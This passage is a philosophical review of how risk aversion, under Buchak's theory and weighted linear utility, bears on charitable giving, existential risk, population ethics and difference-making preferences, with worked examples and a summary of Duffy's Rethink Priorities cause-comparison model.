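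Buchak defends her principle by appealing to what we can justify to each person. Mogensen thinks this means we should first value the gamble from each person's point of view and then combine the results, which would rule out tossing the coin. Pettigrew instead adds up everyone's welfare first and then applies a shared risk attitude to the total. He can't easily switch to Mogensen's method, because he is addressing people who want to maximise total welfare, and that method sometimes selects an option that is certain to produce less of it.

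Pettigrew (2023), in *Utilitarianism and risk*, replies that we primarily need to justify our attitude to risk, rather than the choice itself, to the people affected. He compares this with a disagreement about probabilities. Suppose we are choosing for two people who have the same evidence but reasonably disagree about whether the stock market will rise. Utilitarianism requires us to promote their total welfare but doesn't specify whose probabilities to use, so we may look for probabilities that we could justify to both. Pettigrew thinks we can do the same with attitudes to risk.

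In the published version of the paper, Mogensen (2024) answers that this would not satisfy Afryea and Beom-seok. We could tell them that we had used their own risk function, but any other function would have led to the same choice. He adds that if only good consequences matter, and no reasonable risk function promotes them better than any other, then a consequentialist has no moral reason to prefer the one that other people have.

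Pettigrew is right that utilitarianism doesn't settle which attitude to risk to use if rationality permits many. But a risk-neutral utilitarian could use her own, and Pettigrew needs a reason why she may not. Mogensen's objection therefore weakens Pettigrew's conclusion about all donors but not the one about risk-averse donors. The objection doesn't depend on Buchak's formula, because the example works with any theory, including WLU, on which each of the two people would rather keep the 5.

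In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) question whether we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk. If such an attitude is only a person's judgement about how to pursue her goals, it doesn't show what is in her interest, so we have little reason to adopt it unless we represent her. They think a duty not to impose serious risks of harm without consent would explain the climbing case more naturally. It would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk.

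### People who may never exist

A further difficulty arises when our choices affect who will exist. In one of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, you can have a child in your twenties who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and who will grow up to be risk-averse. Or you can wait until your thirties and have a different child, who is certain to have a satisfactory life but will grow up to love risk. The first child's attitude to risk favours waiting, while the second's favours taking the gamble. So whichever you do, deferring to the child you have implies that you should have done the other.

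Judging each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if you chose it might avoid this, but it can favour a worse option. Suppose you will have a child with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life wherever you live. A child raised in the suburbs will be risk-averse, and one raised in the city will love risk. The city child would value the gamble more highly, so on this approach you should move to the city even if life there is slightly worse for children in every respect.

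Pettigrew anticipates part of this problem. He suggests that if we would reject a risky option no matter which possible population we were choosing for, we should also reject it when we don't know which one will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population will be risk-averse, and point out that the puzzles arise again even if the populations differ only in how risk-averse they are.

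Mogensen raises a related problem for his own preferred method. To value a gamble from someone's point of view, we need to know how well off she would be in every outcome, but he thinks a person has no level of welfare in an outcome where she never exists. We could consider only people who are certain to exist, but then respect for attitudes to risk would have little bearing on the distant future. Alternatively, for each possible population, we could value the gamble for each member on the assumption that this population exists, and add up the results. We would then apply the risk function again to the totals for the different populations.

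Mogensen credits Timothy Luke Williamson with an example that defeats this last proposal. It concerns three people and three equally likely states of the world, with a dash where someone does not exist:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, in gamble G | 0 | 0 | – |
| Csaba, in gamble H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gamble H differs from G only in that Csaba exists in state 3 and has a life worth living. That can hardly make things worse for anyone. But states 2 and 3 now contain the same three people, so the method groups those states together and treats Afryea and Beom-seok as each facing a gamble between 0 and 10. With r(p) = p², the value falls from 6.67 for G to 4.56 for H.

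Replacing Buchak's theory with WLU does not solve the problem. With w(u) = 10/(10 + u), for example, the value falls from 7.5 to about 5.9. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer Williamson's theory to Buchak's. The puzzles about which child to have also arise under any theory that allows people to differ in their attitudes to risk.

### Reducing the risk of a miserable future

Even a donor who is right to fear the miserable future need not want humanity to end. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that she could work directly against what might make the future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. For a given reduction in the probability of misery, it is better to make a happy or middling future more likely than to make extinction more likely. This follows from stochastic dominance, so it holds under expected utility theory, Buchak's theory and WLU.

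In Pettigrew's model, a donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. Another charity would do more good with the same money if it could turn that one-in-a-trillion chance of misery into a chance of a middling future. Whether any charity can do so is an empirical question, and threats such as totalitarianism might return after we had dealt with them. But it is hard to believe that ending humanity would be easier than making this improvement.

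Trying to end humanity might also increase the risk of misery. A voluntary end would require practically everyone to stop having children, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think it more plausible that extinction would come from war, climate catastrophe or dangerous technology. If any of these failed to kill everyone, the survivors could be left in a much worse world.

Their last example does depend on the formula. Suppose there is a 70% chance that civilisations on Earth and one other planet will both become utopias, and otherwise both will become dystopias. We are risk-averse enough to think the gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. We can go extinct now, or wait and go extinct later, with a 50% chance of first developing the means to prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Waiting seems better, since it might spare the other planet a gamble we consider unacceptable.

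On Buchak's theory, however, waiting can be worse than extinction now. If a utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0, then with r(p) = p² extinction now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5. The chance of emptying the other planet adds a middle-ranked outcome, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. This cannot happen under WLU. Waiting gives an even chance of the original gamble or two empty planets, so if two empty planets are better than the original gamble, Betweenness implies that waiting is better too. So a follower of WLU who was risk-averse enough to want humanity to end would still have a reason to delay it.

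## Should risk-averse donors prefer near-term causes?

Suppose now that humanity's survival would clearly be good. A cautious donor may still prefer the disease charity, because the other one will probably achieve nothing. Whether caution supports that choice depends on what she is cautious about. In the following example, the world is worth 1,000 units of utility if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one:

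| | No catastrophe (90%) | Catastrophe that her donation can't stop (9.9%) | Catastrophe that her donation can stop (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Disease charity | 1,001 | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophe charity | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Each donation adds one unit in expectation. The disease charity adds it whatever happens, so the gap between the good and bad outcomes stays the same. The catastrophe charity achieves nothing 99.9% of the time, but when it helps, it does so in what would have been the worst case. A donor averse to bad worlds should therefore prefer the catastrophe charity, while one averse to achieving nothing should prefer the disease charity.

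In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues call the second attitude difference-making risk aversion. The next table gives each donation's value under both attitudes, using r(p) = p² for Buchak's theory and w(u) = 1,000/(1,000 + u) for WLU. The figures follow from these formulas, not from a published study.

| | Disease charity | Catastrophe charity |
|---|---|---|
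| Expected utility | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Improvement in the world, REU | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Improvement in the world, WLU | 1.07 | 1.65 |
| Donor's own difference, REU | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| Donor's own difference, WLU | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Here the choice between Buchak's theory and WLU doesn't affect which charity ranks higher. It matters much more whether the donor applies the formula to the whole world or to her own effect on it.

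### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak distinguishes two kinds of programme that offer a small chance of a huge benefit. Existential insurance makes a terrible event less likely, as a campaign against nuclear weapons might. An existential lottery ticket makes a wonderful event, such as the settlement of other planets, more likely. She compares both with a programme that is sure to do a little good.

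In Buchak's example, the terrible event has a utility of −100, the wonderful one 100, and the ordinary course of things 0. Each programme adds one unit in expectation. If we assume that the terrible and wonderful events each start with a 5% chance, then for a risk-averse person with r(p) = p², the insurance is worth 1.91, the steady programme 1.00 and the lottery ticket 0.11. Someone who likes risk ranks them in the opposite order. As Buchak points out, neither person puts the steady programme first.

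To prefer near-term causes, a donor has to be averse to ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. On the rule Buchak uses, the donor values an option under the most and the least favourable probabilities that she can't rule out, and takes a weighted average. Suppose the insurance lowers the chance of the terrible event by somewhere between 0 and 2 percentage points. A risk-neutral donor who gives the favourable case a weight of 0.25 values the insurance at 0.5, half as much as the steady programme. If she is also risk-averse, with r(p) = p², she values it at 0.96, so her risk aversion nearly offsets her ambiguity aversion. If she instead gave the favourable case a weight of 0.3, this risk-averse donor would buy the insurance.

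This is a better argument for near-term causes than an appeal to risk alone, since we have trials of bednets but not of ways to prevent nuclear war. But it works only if the programmes have similar expected values, which longtermists think is false.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give risk aversion one paragraph in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They say it seems to strengthen their case, because the projects they discuss reduce the risk of catastrophe. A footnote adds that the differences between Buchak's account of risk aversion and the standard one are unimportant for their purposes. The differences matter, however, if survival might lead to a miserable future, because Pettigrew's argument depends on Buchak's formula and mostly fails under WLU. A year later, Greaves and colleagues wrote more cautiously that aversion to bad worlds can either strengthen or weaken the case.

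### Splitting a donation

Risk aversion can also affect how many charities a donor supports. Buchak imagines someone with $200 to give and two charities, each of which will do either 1 or 2 units of good per $100. An expected-utility maximiser has no reason to split the money unless splitting changes what the charities can achieve. Suppose exactly one charity is the more effective kind, and each is equally likely to be that one. Giving everything to one charity does either 2 or 4 units of good, which a donor with r(p) = p² values at 2.5. Splitting the money does 3 units for certain. If each charity instead has an independent, even chance of being the more effective kind, the donor values splitting at 2.625, still slightly more than giving everything to one.

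The calculation assumes that the rest of the world holds no risk. Buchak describes three situations in which a risk-avoider may prefer to give everything to one charity:

- One charity protects against a danger that already exists. If its vitamins treat a disease that may be spreading, and the other charity's vitamins only make healthy people healthier, the first is a form of insurance.
- Other donors have already given much more to one charity, so the way to spread the total is to give everything to the other.
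- The donor is so uncertain about how good the world is that the gift with the higher expected value stochastically dominates the split.

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that donors should not be risk-averse at all. He thinks risk aversion may be appropriate in choices about our own lives, but that we should maximise expected welfare when other people's welfare is at stake.

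### Donors who want to make a difference

Many people who prefer the disease charity would say that they want to be confident of having helped. Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring one option to another exactly when it is better. Their first argument uses a coin toss. With one possible set of numbers, the world will be this good:

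| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 22 |

Option A gives even chances of 10 and 20, while option B gives even chances of 10 and 22. B therefore stochastically dominates A, and anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose it. But A makes a difference of 10 either way, whereas B makes a difference of either 0 or 22. A donor who applies r(p) = p² to the difference she makes values B at only 5.5 and A at 10, so she chooses A. WLU with w(u) = 100/(100 + u) gives B a value of 9.9 and leads to the same mistake. Greaves and colleagues show that any donor with this kind of risk aversion and continuous preferences will still choose A when B is better by a small enough amount.

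The second argument concerns two donors, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose a safe project that saves two lives but also does a small amount of harm, or a risky project that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both donors choose them, exactly one will succeed. Suppose the harm is as bad as losing half a life. With r(p) = p², each donor values the safe project at 1.5 and the risky one at 1, so both choose the safe project. Together they do 3 lives' worth of good, but they would have been certain to save 4 lives if both had chosen the risky project.

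Ordinary altruists also sometimes fail to coordinate. Two friends who want to meet for lunch may go to different restaurants because each guessed wrong about where the other would go. But Rio and Renzo would choose the safe projects even if they knew each other's plans and agreed about all the probabilities. Greaves and colleagues prove that this can't happen to expected-utility maximisers who have the same probabilities and utilities. If they all aim at the same total, none of them has a reason to depart from the plan with the highest expected utility.

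The argument is less decisive against risk aversion in general. Two donors who care only about the world can also end up with a result certainly worse than another available to them, if one is more risk-averse. Greaves and colleagues suggest that these donors fail to coordinate their attitudes, and that Rio and Renzo have no such excuse because their attitudes are identical. Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by being cautious about the difference they make together. But it is hard to say why the group should include only the two of them, and if it includes everyone, they are close to caring about the world again.

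### The case for difference-making

Greaves and colleagues do not say that difference-making preferences are always wrong. They suspect that many donors want their own lives to be meaningful, and a donor who saves a hundred children has plainly done something meaningful. Someone who funds work against a catastrophe that was never going to happen may feel that her sacrifice was for nothing. They reply that if she hoped to find meaning through benevolence, it makes little sense to look for it in preferences that conflict with benevolence.

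That reply doesn't answer someone who thinks that actually helping people matters in its own right. Many of us judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who gets home safely, so we already seem to care about the results of people's acts as well as the risks they take. We can care about results even when we aren't the ones acting. For example, we might think it a terrible waste if a foundation spent its whole budget on a threat that turned out not to exist. But it is easy to care too much about who does the helping. In another of Greaves and colleagues' examples, Jacinta jumps into a pond to save a drowning child before Abdullah, a better rescuer, has the chance.

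A more modest defence treats difference-making as a rule of thumb. A donor can estimate how many children a bednet programme will save, but has little idea how good the whole world is. The rule is risky because it leaves out information that a benevolent person would want, but it doesn't always lead to a dominated choice. In the first table of this section, the disease charity offers a 90% chance of a world worth 1,001, which the catastrophe charity can't provide. Stochastic dominance therefore doesn't rule out giving to the disease charity, even if the general attitude behind the gift is hard to reconcile with benevolence.

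St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, has some sympathy with the attitude but objects to measuring every act against doing nothing. Suppose acting and not acting each have a 50% chance of leading to a tornado, but in different circumstances. The prospects are equally good, yet someone averse to making things worse will refuse to act. Since almost anything we do could have distant effects of this kind, she may end up doing nothing.

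One of St Jules's remedies is to rank each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them, so that the worst outcome of acting is compared with the worst outcome of not acting. This respects stochastic dominance but gives up much of what made difference-making attractive. Another is to use each option in turn as the baseline. Compared with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people, saving one person for certain carries a tiny risk of leaving 999,999 more people to die. A sufficiently cautious donor may then prefer the one-in-a-million chance, so repairing the view could remove its support for near-term causes.

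### Duffy's comparison of charities

In 2023, Laura Duffy applied both theories to a range of causes in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that compares ways of doing good. The study covers the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, as well as lobbying for road safety laws, campaigns to free hens from cages, and two ways of helping farmed shrimp. It also models two kinds of project to reduce existential and other catastrophic risks. The riskier kind has a higher expected value, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Duffy considers the benefits of each kind over two possible time horizons, 100 to 1,000 years and 10,000 to 100,000 years.

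The table shows some of the results for moderate levels of risk aversion. Scores are in powers of ten, so 3 means that $1,000 does at least 1,000 units of good after adjusting for risk, and −3 means that it does at least 1,000 units of harm. A score of 0 means anything between 10 units of harm and 10 units of good. One unit is roughly a year of healthy human life.

| | Expected value | REU, whole world | REU, own difference | WLU, own difference |
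|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier project, long horizon | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Safer project, long horizon | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| Riskier project, short horizon | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Safer project, short horizon | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When Duffy applies Buchak's theory to the whole world, the long-horizon projects still beat the next-best causes by a factor of 5 to 100. Under strong aversion to ambiguity, the riskier project loses its lead and its score falls to −4, but the safer one still scores 3.

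When she applies WLU to differences, even slight risk aversion makes the riskier projects worse than doing nothing. The safer ones are still better than doing nothing at low levels of risk aversion, but not at moderate levels. The results are similar when she applies Buchak's formula to differences. Under that formula, a donor who would need at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up the certainty of saving 10 should reject all the existential-risk projects. An expected-utility maximiser would need only a 1% chance. If r(p) is a power of p, the 3% figure corresponds to about p^1.3, which is milder risk aversion than Pettigrew assumes.

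The negative scores come from the chance of backfiring. A donation that could only help or have no effect would never be worse than doing nothing, however risk-averse the donor.

Duffy also assumes here that a donation makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe. In a separate model, lowering the probability of a catastrophe also counts as making a difference. The long-horizon safer project then scores 4 even under strong ambiguity aversion, while the riskier one falls to −5. So a donor who wants to make a difference can still support work on existential risk if she can find a project that is very likely to reduce it.

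These results come from a 2023 model, and Duffy stresses that many of its inputs are guesses. The model also uses a simplified account of the value of reducing existential risk, which leaves out the possibility of a future full of suffering. Later corrections to the figures for shrimp and malaria did not noticeably change the comparison.

### Does the result come from WLU?

The table as a whole suggests that WLU does not favour near-term causes, although the last column alone might suggest that it does. When the outcomes are differences, WLU and Buchak's theory give almost the same scores, but Buchak's formula gives very different scores when Duffy applies it to the whole world. The table has no column for WLU applied to the whole world.

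Whether WLU is applied to the difference a donor makes or to the world as a whole can change whether she should donate. Suppose that in the world from the start of this section, with its 10% chance of catastrophe, a donation has a 0.2% chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of causing one. With w(u) = 2,000/(2,000 + u), WLU applied to the difference she makes gives the donation a value of −0.67, so she should keep her money. But the donation lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%, and WLU applied to the world with the same weight function gives that reduction a value of 1.36, which favors donating.

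Duffy describes her approach as equivalent to applying WLU to the world with its "background" utility, meaning the value the world would have without the donation, set at zero. She set it at zero because estimating the world's total utility seemed intractable and raised further ethical questions.

Setting the background at zero hides that preventing a catastrophe helps exactly when things would otherwise go worst, which distorts any theory of risk aversion. It also changes the weights in WLU, where even a fixed amount of good elsewhere, such as in a remote galaxy, can alter a choice. With the weight function from the start of this section and a background of zero, a 0.1% chance of adding 1,000 units is worth 0.50. If the background is instead fixed at a million units above the worst possible world, the same chance must be worth at least about 0.999 under WLU to satisfy stochastic dominance.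 A donor who follows WLU should therefore be close to risk-neutral about most gifts that are small compared with the rest of the world. She can still be cautious about an existential catastrophe, because it would change the background.

In a comment on the study, one reader objected that Duffy could have avoided the assumption. To apply Buchak's theory to the world, she had already estimated how bad things would be in eight possible states, counting only malaria, existential catastrophe, and the suffering of hens and shrimp. The reader asked why she did not use the same estimates for WLU, and argued that if leaving out the rest of the world's value is a problem for WLU, it is a problem for Buchak's theory too.

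Duffy could have run the calculation, but WLU needs more information than Buchak's theory does. Leaving out something that is equally good in every state can change a choice under WLU but not under Buchak's theory, so a donor using WLU also needs some idea of how good the world is in total and how bad it could be. Rethink Priorities' researchers returned to difference-making in 2024 and again described a version of WLU with the background set at zero. No published calculation appears to apply WLU to these causes with a realistic background.
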